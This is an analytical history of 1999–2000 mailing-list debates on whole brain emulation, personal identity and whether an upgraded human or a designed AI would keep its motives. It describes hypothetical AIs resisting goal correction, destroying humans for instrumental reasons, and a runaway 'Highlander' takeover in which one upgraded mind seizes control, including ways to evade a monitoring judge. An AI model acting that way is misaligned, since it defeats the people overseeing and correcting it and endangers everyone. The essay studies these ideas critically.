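Which technology comes first still affects the case for funding emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that funding it before human-level AI arrives is probably not cost-effective. The memo finds most of the value in a narrow scenario where emulations greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe and a worldwide moratorium delays AI until they are ready. It considers both conditions unlikely.

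## How a first human upload was supposed to be made and tested

Den Otter and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to make an upload. In July 1999 den Otter began to describe a procedure, and Yudkowsky objected to almost every stage. Some of his objections concerned engineering, while others depended on whether a perfect copy of a person is still that person, a question no experiment could settle.

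### Den Otter's procedure

On 24 July 1999 den Otter wrote that uploading was presumably harder than creating a conscious AI. He took this as a reason to put extra effort into uploading and to discourage people from building conscious machines. Another subscriber, Billy Brown, had advised supporters of uploading to start with neural interfaces, which connect a living brain to a computer. Brown expected these to make people more intelligent long before anyone could upload a whole brain. He thought that by the time complete uploads were possible, many people would already be running mostly in software, with the physical brain as one specialised device among many. Den Otter fully agreed, and said that by "uploading technology" he meant the whole range of such devices.

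Over the following week, however, he described something closer to a single operation. Researchers would begin with increasingly complex animals. Den Otter reasoned that a procedure that worked on an ape would most likely work on a human. Human volunteers would come next, preferably people who did not grasp how much an upload might be able to do. He thought keen gamers would queue to enter the "ultimate game", as in that year's film *eXistenZ*. To limit the risk, technicians would leave the volunteer's brain intact and "switch the consciousness between the brain and the machine". Once these tests succeeded, the project's members would upload themselves together.

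The new uploads would still have only human intelligence, so den Otter added a method for testing improvements. An uploaded person would make a copy of himself, run it much more slowly than himself, and try different settings on it. He would then either delete the copy or merge with it. If a change worked, he would apply it to himself, copy his new state and begin again. Den Otter claimed only that this would reduce the risk.

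### Why den Otter refused to be copied

Merkle and Hanson had both imagined taking a brain apart to record its structure. Den Otter called this kind of uploading "utterly useless from the individual's point of view" because of what he called the copy paradox. If a scanner could record a brain without harming it, the person on the table would get up as before, and a second person with the same memories would wake in the computer. The first person would have no sense of having moved. If the scanner destroyed the brain, the second person would still wake up, but the first would be dead.

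Den Otter would accept even a dramatic change of personality if he stayed conscious and reasonably in control while it happened. He told Yudkowsky that in some respects he was already the opposite of what he had been at the age of 2, 5 or 12. Yudkowsky found it odd that den Otter would give up every part of himself and still insist that the result had started out as him. He asked whether it mattered that one program had begun as den Otter and another as Bill Gates if both ended up in exactly the same state. Den Otter answered that "the raw consciousness, demands continuity", and that he had no such connection to Gates.

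By March 2000 den Otter was willing to call continuity an illusion, but one he happened to like. He told Yudkowsky that asking him to forget about it was like asking Yudkowsky to forget about the Singularity. Yudkowsky replied that he would do that if necessary, and that den Otter should let go of an irrational prejudice.

Animal tests could not have resolved this disagreement. Both men would have expected a well-made upload of an ape to behave like the original, so its behaviour would not have shown whether the original had survived.

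A surgical technique provides some evidence against den Otter's requirement that he stay conscious. To treat certain brain aneurysms, surgeons cool a patient until all neurons stop communicating, for up to an hour. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth discusses this operation in his 2010 essay *killed by bad philosophy*. Patients wake up and everyone treats them as the people they were before, which suggests that a person can survive a complete break in brain activity. It is weaker evidence that a person can survive a destructive scan, because the surgical patient wakes with the same brain.

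Den Otter's reversible transfer is also hard to reconcile with his objection to copies. If the brain stays intact while the machine runs the mind, the same information exists in two places, as it would after a scan. He never explained how moving a consciousness would differ from making a copy and pausing the original. Reversing the transfer would also be difficult, because technicians would have to write the volunteer's new memories into living brain tissue. Otherwise, the volunteer would wake up remembering nothing of the machine.

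Replacing the brain piece by piece avoids creating a second complete mind, but leaves no intact brain to return to. In December 1999 den Otter suggested that there might never be a single uploading procedure. People might instead add hardware to their bodies and brains until the biological parts became redundant, which he thought would remove many of the risks.

### Destructive and gradual uploading

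Yudkowsky's first objection was that a "rough, destructive, but adequate scan" would probably come before a perfect one that left the brain unharmed. This engineering claim is plausible, because technicians can slice and photograph dead tissue for as long as they like, whereas in a living brain they would have to reach every cell without disturbing it.

Den Otter replied that nanotechnology would close the gap. He pointed out that Merkle's estimate did not include nanotechnology, and that Yudkowsky himself expected very rapid progress after the first assembler, so it was strange to put uploading 25 years after assemblers and non-destructive uploading 45 years after them. This was a fair criticism of the dates. In March 2000 Yudkowsky returned to a better argument from his plan, that nanotechnological weapons would be easier to make than devices for working on neurons. Nanotechnology might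 solve den Otter's problem, but people would first have to survive its arrival.

Other subscribers returned to the choice between destructive and gradual methods in July 2000. Robert Bradbury called the destructive method a "copyload" and the gradual one an "evoload". A copyload would need only very fine tissue slicers, microscopes and ways to identify the chemicals at each synapse. Bradbury thought this might be feasible in about ten years, though slow and very expensive. He estimated that the brain map alone would take up 5 terabytes. He still preferred the evoload, although it would need very advanced biotechnology or medical nanotechnology to monitor a living brain in real time over many years.

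Hanson replied that preferences would have little effect on the outcome. He expected somebody to make a single destructive upload for less than $1 billion, well before advanced nanotechnology, because it would earn a vast amount of money. He thought the first few thousand uploads, or perhaps the first few tens, would then dominate the upload economy, and wrote that "the game is basically over" by the time the evoloads appeared.

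In September 2000, after Samantha Atkins suggested augmenting humans step by step, Leitl extended his earlier doubts about implants to the gradual method. He thought somebody could breed an AI in 20 to 30 years, and he expected augmentation to have made hardly any progress by then.

Den Otter's view of identity therefore ruled out the method that most of the others thought would work first. He had to wait for another method, which even its supporters expected to come later.

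### Suicide volunteers

Yudkowsky inferred from the order of the scans that the first people to upload would be "suicide volunteers". He thought that if they turned out to be charitable, it would be much safer to go in the second wave. If they did not, he doubted that a person who had changed that much would still count as the same person. In a March 1999 passage that Yudkowsky quoted, Michael Lorrey had argued to den Otter that somebody always has to go first, and that a number of people would have to serve in the test phase before customers could buy the procedure.

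Some list members volunteered to be uploaded. In July 2000 Emlyn offered to undergo a destructive scan with a 10% chance of success, provided he was already in cryonic suspension (frozen after legal death in the hope of later revival). A cryonics customer on the list wanted a 90% chance that the scan would capture all the relevant information. Emlyn thought anyone that cautious would miss the first wave of uploads. He drew a comparison with Utopia, an online strategy game with about 60,000 players. Thousands of them were competent, so the few who reached the top had mostly taken large risks and been lucky. He expected the same to be true of the first successful uploads.

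Hanson replied that this was the wrong strategy for someone who wanted to go on living, because it meant "a 90% chance of dying completely forever". He said Emlyn should get rich and wait.

Both could be right. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, ten volunteers would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one upload, although each of them would probably die. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a weak reason to think that nobody would make an upload, but it is much stronger against den Otter, who wanted to survive personally.

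The odds might also improve faster than Emlyn assumed. Hanson distinguished between a scan that misses important information, which destroys the brain for nothing, and a simulation with the wrong settings. If the scan is good, researchers can correct the settings and run the same data again, so one volunteer might be enough for many attempts.

### Testing an upgrade

Animals could help test the copying, but Yudkowsky pointed out that "there's more to uploading than scanning". The person also had to become a Power, a mind far beyond human intelligence. An uploaded ape could show that the model of each neuron was accurate, but not what would happen to a human mind that became a Power.

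Den Otter's slow copies were an answer to this objection, since they would let him test each change on a human mind before adopting it. Small steps also made sense if, as Yudkowsky thought, a mind that changed gradually could build new structures to replace the old ones, while several sudden changes at once carried a serious risk of insanity.

A weakness of the method is that an upload unaware of its own faults might sincerely report that an upgrade had gone well. Yudkowsky's favourite medical example, anosognosia, helps to explain this. Some patients with damage to the right side of the brain have a paralysed left arm or leg and do not know it. They invent excuses for not moving the limb and become angry when anyone corrects them.

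Den Otter's procedure offers some protection at the first step, because the unaltered original watches the copy from outside. But once the original adopts the change, he judges the next copy with an altered mind that includes any fault he missed. He could keep an earlier version of himself to check later copies, although den Otter did not suggest this. But after enough upgrades, the earlier version could not understand the mind it was examining.

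Den Otter wanted the original to run much faster than the copies so that he would stay in control, but this would also mean that the original needed much longer to find faults that develop slowly. If a copy runs at a hundredth of the original's speed, the original must live through a century to observe one year of the copy's life.

### The superhuman helper

Yudkowsky's most sweeping objection, made on 28 July 1999, was that high-fidelity uploading "simply isn't possible without a transhuman observer to help". He argued that until a superintelligence existed, everyone who uploaded would be a suicide volunteer. He admitted that he could be wrong but, from looking at the technology, did not think he was. Den Otter replied "Assumptions, assumptions" and argued that since people could not count on help from a superintelligence, they would have to try it themselves. If they could upload a dog,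 a dolphin and a monkey, he said, they could probably upload a human. Yudkowsky called this a "Big 'if'" and told him to go ahead, but not to ask anyone else to wait.

Yudkowsky applied the claim both to copying a brain accurately and to turning the copied person into a Power. On the second point, he argued that human minds are messy and did not evolve to tolerate changes to their basic structure. A person of ordinary intelligence might well be unable to foresee what such changes would do.

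Yudkowsky offered no comparable argument about copying, and Hanson had already published one on the other side. Hanson compared copying a brain to porting software, which implies that technicians need accurate models of the brain's small parts but need not understand the whole mind. In his 1994 essay he expected most "proto-uploads", brain models that are not quite good enough, to go crazy or attempt suicide because details such as hormones would be wrong. But the remedy he proposed in 2000 was ordinary laboratory work. Researchers would check their neuron models in dishes and then in animals. That might take a very long time, but Yudkowsky did not say which part of it exceeded human ability.

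Yudkowsky told Brian Atkins, however, that one need only speed up the first upload to get a Singularity. The two statements are compatible if a rough upload could think quickly but would not preserve the person it came from. But the rough upload could then become the superhuman helper itself, and nobody would need to design an AI first.

In March 2000 Yudkowsky allowed for something like this, though he still considered it impossible to upload someone perfectly on the first try. He described a possible route in which people got hold of medical nanotechnology and adapted it to connect their brains to computers. The resulting "mild transhumans" might then be clever enough to work out how to upload themselves. This route needed only moderately enhanced humans, rather than the Power he had previously thought necessary. He thought it improbable, mainly because he expected the nanotechnology war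 to come first.

Den Otter had proposed that, after tests on rodents, dogs and monkeys, a much simpler machine could run the upload sequence. He called it a "dumb" AI, by which he meant a fancy computer. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build one. He argued that an AI intelligent enough to be useful would also see that it needed to improve itself, and he would not trust a less intelligent one to upload him anyway. Software that traces neurons in images of brain tissue now does part of the work of uploading without redesigning itself, which counts against his claim about useful AI, though tracing a neuron is a much narrower task than supervising an upload.

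### Leitl's immature and mature uploads

On 29 September 2000 J. R. Molloy asked Leitl what he meant by "mature uploads". Leitl replied by distinguishing two kinds of upload.

An immature upload is a detailed emulation of a person's neurons, derived more or less directly from a scan of the brain's anatomy. Leitl suggested a "compartmental" model, which divides each neuron into short segments and calculates the electrical state of each. The resulting person might live forever and would have far more control over himself and his simulated surroundings, but would otherwise be "very human".

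A mature upload has edited that data extensively, or has evolved from it, and runs in a form that suits the hardware. It thinks between a thousand and a million times faster than a living human and needs a fraction of the computing resources of an immature upload. At the top speed, it would experience a year in about 32 seconds. Leitl also tested maturity by whether a population of uploads can coexist with AIs that arose through evolutionary algorithms, without the AIs wiping it out.

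Leitl proposed to upload the nematode worm *C. elegans* first, then the fruit fly, some suitable intermediate animal, the mouse and finally the human. The first human upload would still be an intermediate step, because human uploads would have to mature before they could compete with an evolved AI. A project could therefore upload a human and still be overtaken by such an AI. Leitl wanted nobody to build one until the uploads had matured.

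Researchers could make an immature upload without understanding how the brain thinks, but the second stage, re-encoding the mind efficiently, would also require knowing which details matter. Leitl wrote only that there was "supposedly" a path from immature to mature, and expected the uploads to follow it. Everyone else would have to rely on the uploads being kind enough to protect them from AI and not kill them.

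Leitl wanted people to upload first and enhance themselves afterwards. Yudkowsky's detour of March 2000, which he considered improbable and did not recommend, put slight enhancement first so that better minds could handle the transfer. Leitl's order avoids the surgery he considered so difficult, and anyone editing software can pause it or restore an earlier version. But people of ordinary intelligence would have to make the first human upload, which Yudkowsky thought they could not do well.

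Molloy dismissed both kinds of upload as purely hypothetical, along with the ideal computing material on which the mature ones would run. Leitl had at least proposed a first step that people could check, which was to build realistic models of individual nematodes. Researchers still had no validated model by December 2025, but his estimate of 10 to 15 years assumed that somebody would fund a large project immediately.

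### Uninformed volunteers and deleted copies

Den Otter wanted test subjects who did not understand the potential of uploading "for obvious reasons". He presumably feared that anyone who did would use the opportunity to become a Power before the project's members could. Yudkowsky told him that there was no way to find unwitting subjects "short of grabbing random derelicts off the street". Den Otter replied that willing but "clueless" people were easy to find, and that a reversible procedure need not be very dangerous. This answers the worry about recruitment, but the volunteers would still have agreed to an experiment whose importance the organisers were deliberately hiding from them.

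The secrecy might not even have worked. A gamer who woke up inside a computer would soon learn a good deal about being an upload, and would have become one before den Otter did.

Hal Finney raised the question of consent again in July 2000, after Hanson suggested that the first upload might be a cryonics patient, who would be legally dead. Finney called using such patients as guinea pigs "the height of immorality", since they could not have given informed consent. He also expected several people to die before an upload worked, and thought that public opposition would be overwhelming. Hanson answered that many patients could consent in advance, though not to the details of a particular experiment, and that the same was true of almost any attempt to revive them. He doubted that the public would object, because people would then have to accept that frozen patients were alive, and therefore that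 society had been killing most of its elderly for decades. Hanson was predicting public opinion more than defending the practice, and he conceded that it "might not be right".

A volunteer can consent only for himself, even if he understands everything involved. The cryonics customer who volunteered in July 2000 was happy for researchers to run his scan in many trial simulations, but asked them to stop any in which he seemed to be in excessive pain. If those simulations were conscious, each would be a separate person subject to a decision the original volunteer had made.

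Yudkowsky raised the same problem with den Otter in August 1999, asking whether den Otter's copies would mind being killed. Den Otter suggested altering them so that they lacked "free will", or merging with them so that nobody died. He added that a copy could not do much if it disagreed, because the original would be faster and would control the test.

None of these answers is satisfactory. A copy without free will would be a poor guide to how an upgrade affects a person's judgement, which is one of the main things den Otter needed to know. He would merge only with "the good ones", so the copies that had gone wrong would still die. Nor does a copy consent just because it is unable to resist. When den Otter refused to be scanned, he believed that a copy of him would be a different person. That makes the problem worse, because deleting a copy would then mean killing somebody else.

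Leitl was willing to go further with people who refused to upload, and used the Amish as his example. He wrote that they should have a choice, but that he would upload those who said no "by force", erase their memory of it and give them the illusion that their lives had continued without a break. They could then live as before for as long as he could spare the resources. Leitl admitted that this was "ethically iffy", and if den Otter was right about copies, it would also have killed them.

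## Whether an upgraded human or a designed AI would keep its motives

Both camps expected the first Power to redesign itself many times, whether it began as a person or a program. Den Otter and Yudkowsky disagreed about which kind of mind was more likely to keep its original motives, and at times doubted that any mind could. In September 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that he trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs. Den Otter said he could understand that, but asked, "do you trust AI more than *yourself*?"

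### Who should be the first Power

On 25 March 1999 several list members argued about whom to trust to become the first Power. Den Otter trusted only himself. He wrote that humans could not predict what any Power would do, so every Power other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, whether it had started as a human or as an AI. He would rather have no Singularity than live at the mercy of "posthuman Gods", and he thought a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay it until they could become a Power themselves.

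Michael Lorrey thought people could choose the first uploads for their character. He proposed testing candidates with lie detectors and voice stress analysis, then having them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter replied that this would catch only bad liars and openly unstable people, and that candidates could bribe the investigators. He also doubted that good character would last. He wrote that even the most benevolent person could easily become a genocidal Power, and that although the reverse might also happen, he would not bet his life on it.

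Den Otter's doubt about benevolent volunteers applied equally to himself. Yudkowsky argued that if AI Powers were hostile, Powers that began as humans would almost certainly be hostile too. Later that day he said he would trust no mind unless he could see its source code. He said he would trust Elisson, the AI he was planning, over himself, because he knew how the motives of both worked. Yudkowsky thought den Otter trusted his own mind only because den Otter did not know how it was built.

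Yudkowsky suggested that an organisation able to upload people would pick someone altruistic, such as the subscriber Lee Daniel Crocker. Crocker answered, in a message that Lorrey quoted, "I wouldn't trust me if I were them." He explained that he was an altruist because he needed other people's cooperation, and tolerated their goals partly because he was unsure of his own. A superintelligent Crocker might have neither reason for altruism or tolerance. If it concluded that some people's atoms had a better use, it might act on that conclusion, since Crocker described himself as "more committed to rationality than to humanity".

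Crocker had described how a decent person might become dangerous without any damage to his mind, because he no longer needed anyone. A lie detector could not detect this in advance, since the candidate would be telling the truth about his present motives. Lorrey proposed building restrictions like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into every upload until there were about 10,000 uploads, enough to limit the influence of any one of them.

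Yudkowsky expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to reach the same moral truths, whatever ideas it started with, so he was less worried about the character of mature Powers. He worried more that a mind only slightly beyond human level might run amok before it reached those truths. He therefore wanted to know whether a human or an AI was more likely to get through the early stages safely.

### Whether a superintelligence would need anyone else

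In July 1999 den Otter called the AI-first approach "reckless to the point of being suicidal", in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted. Den Otter argued that a superintelligence would have no more reason to help people than people have to respect ants. He thought humans had evolved altruism, bonding and honour because they were weak and had to cooperate. A superintelligence would not be weak, so it would discard any such traits it had. It would then see humans as a possible source of competitors and try to control everything.

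Max More objected that den Otter was treating every gain for one party as a loss for another. By that reasoning, he argued, adults should keep children ignorant and rich countries should fear Africa's development. He thought even superintelligences would benefit from having more minds to trade with.

Den Otter replied that a superintelligence could build more computing hardware when it met an obstacle, and could remove its own desire for company. Other minds would therefore bring it no benefit, and their value to it would be negative because they would use up resources and might have conflicting goals.

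More's argument can hold even when one trading partner is better at everything. But trade protects the weaker party only while its cooperation is worth more than the resources the stronger party could take. Yudkowsky accepted den Otter's claim that a superintelligence would not need peers. More shared den Otter's preference for improving humans. He had no interest in being superseded by something better and wanted to "*become* something better".

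Yudkowsky's main reply was that den Otter's argument applied just as much to uploaded humans. Evolution had produced selfishness as well as altruism, so a mind that discarded one as a relic might discard the other. In January 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that if becoming a Power could destroy his concern for others, it was equally likely to destroy his concern for himself.

Den Otter thought altruism was merely a strategy that served selfishness. Yudkowsky answered that the two were independent adaptations. Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies, so an individual's lifespan makes no difference to it if he has plenty of grandchildren.

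He was probably right that neither motive is simply a by-product of the other, but one might last longer. A mind that has lost all its inherited feelings and still wants something usually has a reason to keep existing, to pursue it, but no such general reason to care about humans. Den Otter's argument therefore did not depend on selfishness surviving as an emotion.

### Survival as a means and as an end

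Den Otter maintained that some selfishness was necessary because survival was a prerequisite for everything else. Yudkowsky restated this as a claim that survival is a subgoal of every goal, meaning a step towards achieving it. He gave the counterexample of a person whose goal is to maximise human pleasure, who might reasonably die in a raid on people trying to prevent it. Survival therefore serves most goals, but not all. Yudkowsky accused den Otter of moving from "most" to "all" without argument, then treating survival as a supergoal (something pursued for its own sake), and finally calling it the only rational supergoal.

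AI safety researchers now use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that minds with very different goals would share subgoals such as survival and power. Yudkowsky added that such reasoning does not favour the person doing it, because any mind with the same goal could hold the power that the goal requires. He thought an AI could serve his goals better and with fewer resources than an upgraded copy of himself, so he gave its survival priority over his own. If AIs killed him because his goals no longer required him, he would not mind.

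At this time Yudkowsky did not think people should try to keep their original motives. He called trying to do so "selfness" and thought it needlessly constrained planning. He told den Otter that if den Otter became a Power, Yudkowsky would accept its word on what mattered.

On 5 August 1999 den Otter argued instead that people pursue goals because success gives them pleasure, so pleasure was the real end and survival was a means to it. He said Yudkowsky would give up a potential infinity of pleasure for a moment's satisfaction if he let an AI kill him.

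Yudkowsky had already objected that pleasure only indicates success, and that a mind that makes pleasure its goal might as well settle for thinking it is happy. Den Otter saw no difference between thinking he was happy and being happy.

In March 2000 Yudkowsky argued that a designed mind could avoid the human ability to get pleasure without achieving one's goals. Humans feel pleasure when they achieve their goals, and choose their actions on the basis of pleasure and pain, so they can bypass the goals by changing what pleases them. An AI could instead predict the outcome of each action and compare it directly with its goals. It would not later give itself a pleasure system, because its existing goals would have to favour the change, and a goal such as protecting people would give it no reason to start wanting bliss.

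By then den Otter had conceded that survival was a "super-subgoal" and that survival for its own sake was "rather pointless", but his argument only required it to be a subgoal. On 18 March he reasoned that any mind with goals must stay alive to achieve them, and that staying alive requires control over its surroundings. He argued that other intelligent beings reduce that control, so the mind must judge whether they are threats or benefits. He thought a mind with no self at all would probably do nothing.

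Yudkowsky replied that an AI could have goals without favouring itself. He compared den Otter's prediction to expecting an operating system, which exists to run programs, to kill them all because it cannot trust them. An AI whose purpose was to protect humans would defeat that purpose if it destroyed them for safety.

This is a good answer for an AI with that particular goal, but it does not help with most other goals. Yudkowsky conceded that it might be logical for an AI to destroy humans if they threatened its goal of manufacturing shoes. Den Otter agreed that there would presumably be no problem as long as the AI kept its original instruction to protect people, but he expected it to lose that instruction through a glitch or some process that nobody yet understood.

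### How an upgraded person might lose his motives

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that human emotions and truth-seeking had evolved separately, under different pressures. He argued that as a mind grew more intelligent, it would repeatedly re-examine its goals with new mental machinery. A goal that evolution had imposed without deeper justification would have to survive every re-examination, because nothing would bring it back once it disappeared. He therefore thought it wishful to expect a superintelligent version of oneself to enjoy chocolate.

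By March 2000 Yudkowsky had a more detailed account of how a person would change. Den Otter wanted to keep his ego until he was certain that it was a handicap. Yudkowsky answered that the anxiety behind this caution might be one of the first things to disappear. Someone with fine control over his emotions could stop feeling anxious about mistakes and merely calculate the probability of making one. He would then find it easier to make other changes, which would further reduce the anxiety that might have stopped him.

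Sudden changes could also drive a person insane or fix a piece of circular reasoning in their mind. But Yudkowsky could not predict what he would want afterwards even if he changed slowly and stayed sane. He thought an AI would be safer because its makers could design it to tolerate change.

However, he had been much less confident in AI only a few months earlier. In 1998 he had applied the argument about unjustified goals to AIs as well. He saw an 85% chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, rational goals were certain to displace arbitrary ones in any seed AI that humans could design. He considered goals programmed by humans arbitrary.

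On 28 July 1999, Yudkowsky put the chance of preserving any chosen motive in an AI at zero, though he considered it "a more plausible zero" than in a human. In the same message, he said that even for selfish reasons he would "rather trust an AI than *me*".

In March 2000 Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might have "momentum", meaning that it would keep following its original instructions, for lack of anything better to do, unless some objective morality overrode them. If this later view is correct, the comparison with humans favours AI much more. The Singularity Institute's work on Friendly AI grew out of the hope that it was correct.

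Yudkowsky's evidence about humans came partly from watching himself. He called himself a "neurohack", meaning that his brain was naturally unusual, and said that introspection and cognitive science had transformed his personality. He warned that den Otter's personality would look like "something that went through a shredder" if den Otter went through the same experience. In 1996 Yudkowsky had been sure that the Singularity was good and that the Powers would be kind. By 1999 he said he had no idea what was good and did not care whether he or humanity survived.

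This shows that thinking hard about one's goals can change them a great deal, but it is weak evidence about what upgrading a brain would do. Yudkowsky was one person between the ages of 17 and 20, when many people change their convictions, and he had not altered his neurons. He also did not report going insane. He encouraged den Otter to let go of his prejudices too, promising that den Otter's mind would go on as before, "just a little cleaner".

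His other evidence was anosognosia, a condition in which paralysed patients do not know that they are paralysed. It supports his warning that an upgraded person might not notice his own faults. But the patients' brains were damaged by accident rather than changed on purpose, and the patients misjudge a limb rather than their motives. An AI with a fault in the part that monitors itself might make the same kind of mistake. Anosognosia also gives a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's evidence from introspection, since it shows how badly people can misjudge their own minds.

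### Whether an AI deserves more trust than its makers

Den Otter's best reply was that an AI would start out as a human creation, "no doubt flawed", so he had no reason to trust it more than the people who programmed it. Yudkowsky answered that human designers could at least try to make a mind suitable for upgrading, which evolution had never done. He also thought den Otter had no chance of out-upgrading a seed AI.

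But den Otter pointed out that an AI could be superior to humans without being a reliable guide to what is right. Its original program would contain bugs, which might grow worse as it changed itself. Somebody might insert a virus, or the military might build the first AI and put it in a cruise missile. He also reminded Yudkowsky that he had changed his views radically before and might be wrong again.

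Yudkowsky replied in March 2000 that bad programming and faulty hardware could ruin a human upload too, which is true but gives no reason to prefer the AI. He also expected an intelligent AI to find and correct its programmers' errors. That would work for inefficient code, which the AI could recognise as a hindrance to its goals, but not for an error in the goals themselves. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI would reject a pleasure system its existing goals did not favour, and for the same reason an AI with the wrong goals would reject a correction to them. He hoped to reduce this danger by making the AI understand the wishes behind his instructions, so that it could supply anything he had left out.

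Each man had identified a different risk. An upload begins with human motives, including any affection for other people, and nobody has to understand those motives well enough to write them down, but the upload may lose them as it changes. A well-designed AI may be better at keeping its goals, but its designers have to choose the right ones and express them correctly. Even if Yudkowsky was right that human minds would be less stable, an upload might still be safer if designers were likely to get an AI's goals wrong.

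The comparison also depends on how people make the AI. When den Otter said that an AI would have to evolve to become superintelligent, Yudkowsky answered that self-improvement is not evolution and need not produce selfishness, because it involves no competition for mates and no selection pressure. That reply does not cover an AI bred by the Darwinian methods Leitl expected. It also does not cover Hanson's scenario, in which selection among uploads could change their motives even if no upload edited its own mind. Yudkowsky's preference for a mind with visible source code does not favour today's large language models, because their developers can inspect every number inside them but cannot reliably tell what goals those numbers produce.

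### Yudkowsky's dilemma about personal survival

Den Otter also had a good reply to the objection that a Power with different motives could not be him. He said he could lose his personality and still survive, provided he stayed conscious throughout. He noted that drugs and dreams can make people very different for a while, yet they still feel like themselves.

However, it leaves him dependent on one motive, because he would have to go on wanting continuity. In January 2000 Yudkowsky pointed out that den Otter, as a Power, might replace himself with a more efficient mind and not care enough to preserve any connection with his former self. A child who grows up cannot replace himself in this way. Valuing survival as a means to other goals would not necessarily prevent the replacement, since a successor could pursue the same goals. Den Otter gave no reason why his desire for continuity should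 outlast his other desires.

On 26 March 2000 Yudkowsky argued that den Otter would gain nothing by insisting on becoming a Power first. If none of den Otter's thoughts, emotions or original motives remained, he would be as dead as if he had shot himself. If a person could become a Power and "maintain any shred" of himself, then people could have built a Sysop all along.

The claim about the Sysop relies on Yudkowsky's view that humans are "a special case of AIs". If motives can survive in a mind that evolution never designed for rebuilding, they should also survive in one that engineers designed for it. This is a reasonable argument that an AI could keep its goals, but it does not show that anyone could give it benevolent goals to begin with. Uploading might copy human values that no programmer could specify, just as a person can copy a novel without being able to write one. Yudkowsky could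 say that the upload is itself a kind of AI, but then his argument would give no reason to design an AI from scratch.

His claim about death depends on what it takes for a person to survive. If a person consists of his thoughts, emotions and motives, losing all of them is death. Den Otter believed that continuous consciousness was enough for survival. Even if den Otter did die, other people might still care who had become a Power first, because that Power's motives might depend on the mind it grew from. The original mind would stop mattering only if all Powers eventually adopted the same goals.

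The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that only some motives survive. Yudkowsky had considered partial loss in 1998, in a scenario called "The Archive". In it, people become more intelligent until nothing of their old personality remains, but earlier versions of them keep running as separate programs, from the original person to the most intelligent version that still has some of that personality. Yudkowsky gave the scenario a low probability.

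Upgrading might preserve only some of den Otter's motives. If the resulting Power kept his self-interest but lost any concern he had for others, it might be just what he wanted but a disaster for everyone else. If it kept only his concern for others, it might protect humanity without caring about its own survival. He could try to stop upgrading while he still had the motives he valued, but a rival who continued might overtake him.

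Partial loss would also be dangerous in an AI, which might keep most of its instructions but lose the one that protected people. Yudkowsky could argue that designers would make that instruction the most secure, whereas a person would start with whatever arrangement of motives evolution had given him. To choose between an upgraded human and a designed AI, den Otter would still have needed to know how likely each was to keep the motives he cared about.

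## The plan to upload a group at once, and the odds each side gave

Den Otter trusted nobody else to become a Power. In January 2000 he wrote that he would love to be the first, but that it was "hardly realistic". He therefore wanted a group of people to upload at the same moment, so that no member would be at the mercy of another. Yudkowsky thought one of them would inevitably pull ahead and take everything. Both men put numbers on their chances, and Yudkowsky's numbers support his conclusion only for someone who cares much more about surviving than about what he would own afterwards.

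### A project for people who trust nobody

In March 1999 den Otter proposed a "Singularity group", whose members would pool their money and brainpower and transcend at the same time, which in theory gave each an equal chance. He had no idea what would happen next, but thought it "wouldn't be a human problem anymore". He doubted that uploading would ever reach the mass market. He expected a few laboratories to build expensive prototypes and the Singularity to follow quickly, so he thought getting rich was perhaps the most useful thing a transhumanist organisation could do.

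Yudkowsky had said that den Otter would have to hold AI back for 40 years, until ordinary people could upload. On 24 July 1999 den Otter answered that the Singularity would come right after the first wave of uploads, so he needed only 20 years. He called this "very hard, but feasible", and added that some members of the group might later choose to raise the rest of humanity to their level. His reply removes the wait for ordinary customers, but Yudkowsky's 2040 date was for destructive uploading, which den Otter rejected.

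Yudkowsky at first assumed a group of six. Den Otter said it could just as well be 600 or 6,000. In principle a group of almost any size could share the work over the internet, as volunteers were doing in the search for alien radio signals, provided a security system stopped anyone from "ascending on the sly". Yudkowsky asked whether he meant to upload six million people and keep their intelligence synchronised at all times, and put the probability of that at zero. Den Otter thought so few people would want to be in the first wave that the question hardly mattered. (Leitl's later scenario did involve millions.)

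Yudkowsky also doubted that a group planning to become gods and crush everyone else would find many helpers. Den Otter replied that anyone who joined would get an equal chance to upload. Yudkowsky compared this to offering every Linux programmer a computer factory. A larger group could raise more money and recruit more experts, but each new member would have to be uploaded in the first wave and might cheat. When the argument resumed in March 2000, Yudkowsky assumed a group of a thousand people.

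### Keeping the uploads in step

Uploading the members together would not keep them equal once they began to upgrade themselves. On 1 August 1999 den Otter suggested that non-sentient AIs might keep them synchronised "to a certain level", after which each upload would look after his own interests unless they decided to merge.

In November Yudkowsky asked him how he planned to do it. Yudkowsky had been working out how he would maintain his own mind as an upload, and he wanted three people involved. Two would take turns modifying suspended versions of each other, while the third stayed unmodified and supervised. Any of the three would probably have a chance to seize power, so a community of selfish uploads would need a more complicated arrangement, with more ways to go wrong.

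Yudkowsky also offered to help. In a passage den Otter quoted on 1 December, he said he would run the group through the machinery, start everyone at once and walk away. He could also upload himself, stay at human level and judge whether the others were upgrading at the same pace, or write an AI to do this. Den Otter noted that Yudkowsky was clever enough to hide almost anything in the AI's source code. But he thought Yudkowsky was more trustworthy than most people, and called a specialised uploading AI an "elegant compromize".

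Neither a human judge nor a simple program could do this job for long. A program could ration computing power without understanding the minds that used it. But a member might become more intelligent by finding a better way to think on the same hardware, and a judge of ordinary intelligence might not notice.

By 13 March 2000 den Otter was considering two ways to house the uploads. Each member might have a self-sufficient "escape capsule", which the group would launch into space, so any conflict would be physical. Or they might all share one computer and fight or merge in virtual reality. He admitted that merging into a hive mind would not appeal to individualists, but thought it might be a reasonable compromise, perhaps a necessary one. Capsules would give everyone some protection, but nobody could see what the others were doing to themselves. A shared computer would make monitoring easier,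 but whoever gained control of it would control everyone in it.

He also suggested that artificial minds could speed up some uploads and slow down others until all had reached roughly the same level, and then shut themselves down. This would synchronise the uploads, but they would have to trust AIs more powerful than any of them. Den Otter conceded that the AIs might change before the shutdown and kill everyone.

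### The Highlander scenario

Yudkowsky set out his main objection on 26 March 2000. He wrote that upgrading is "an inherently runaway process", because a more intelligent mind is better at making itself more intelligent. The first member able to rewrite his own source code would see that another might soon build a system to control everybody, and would build his own to prevent this. Even a member with no wish to rule would therefore have a reason to take over. The two men called this the Highlander scenario, after the film in which immortal swordsmen kill one another until only one is left.

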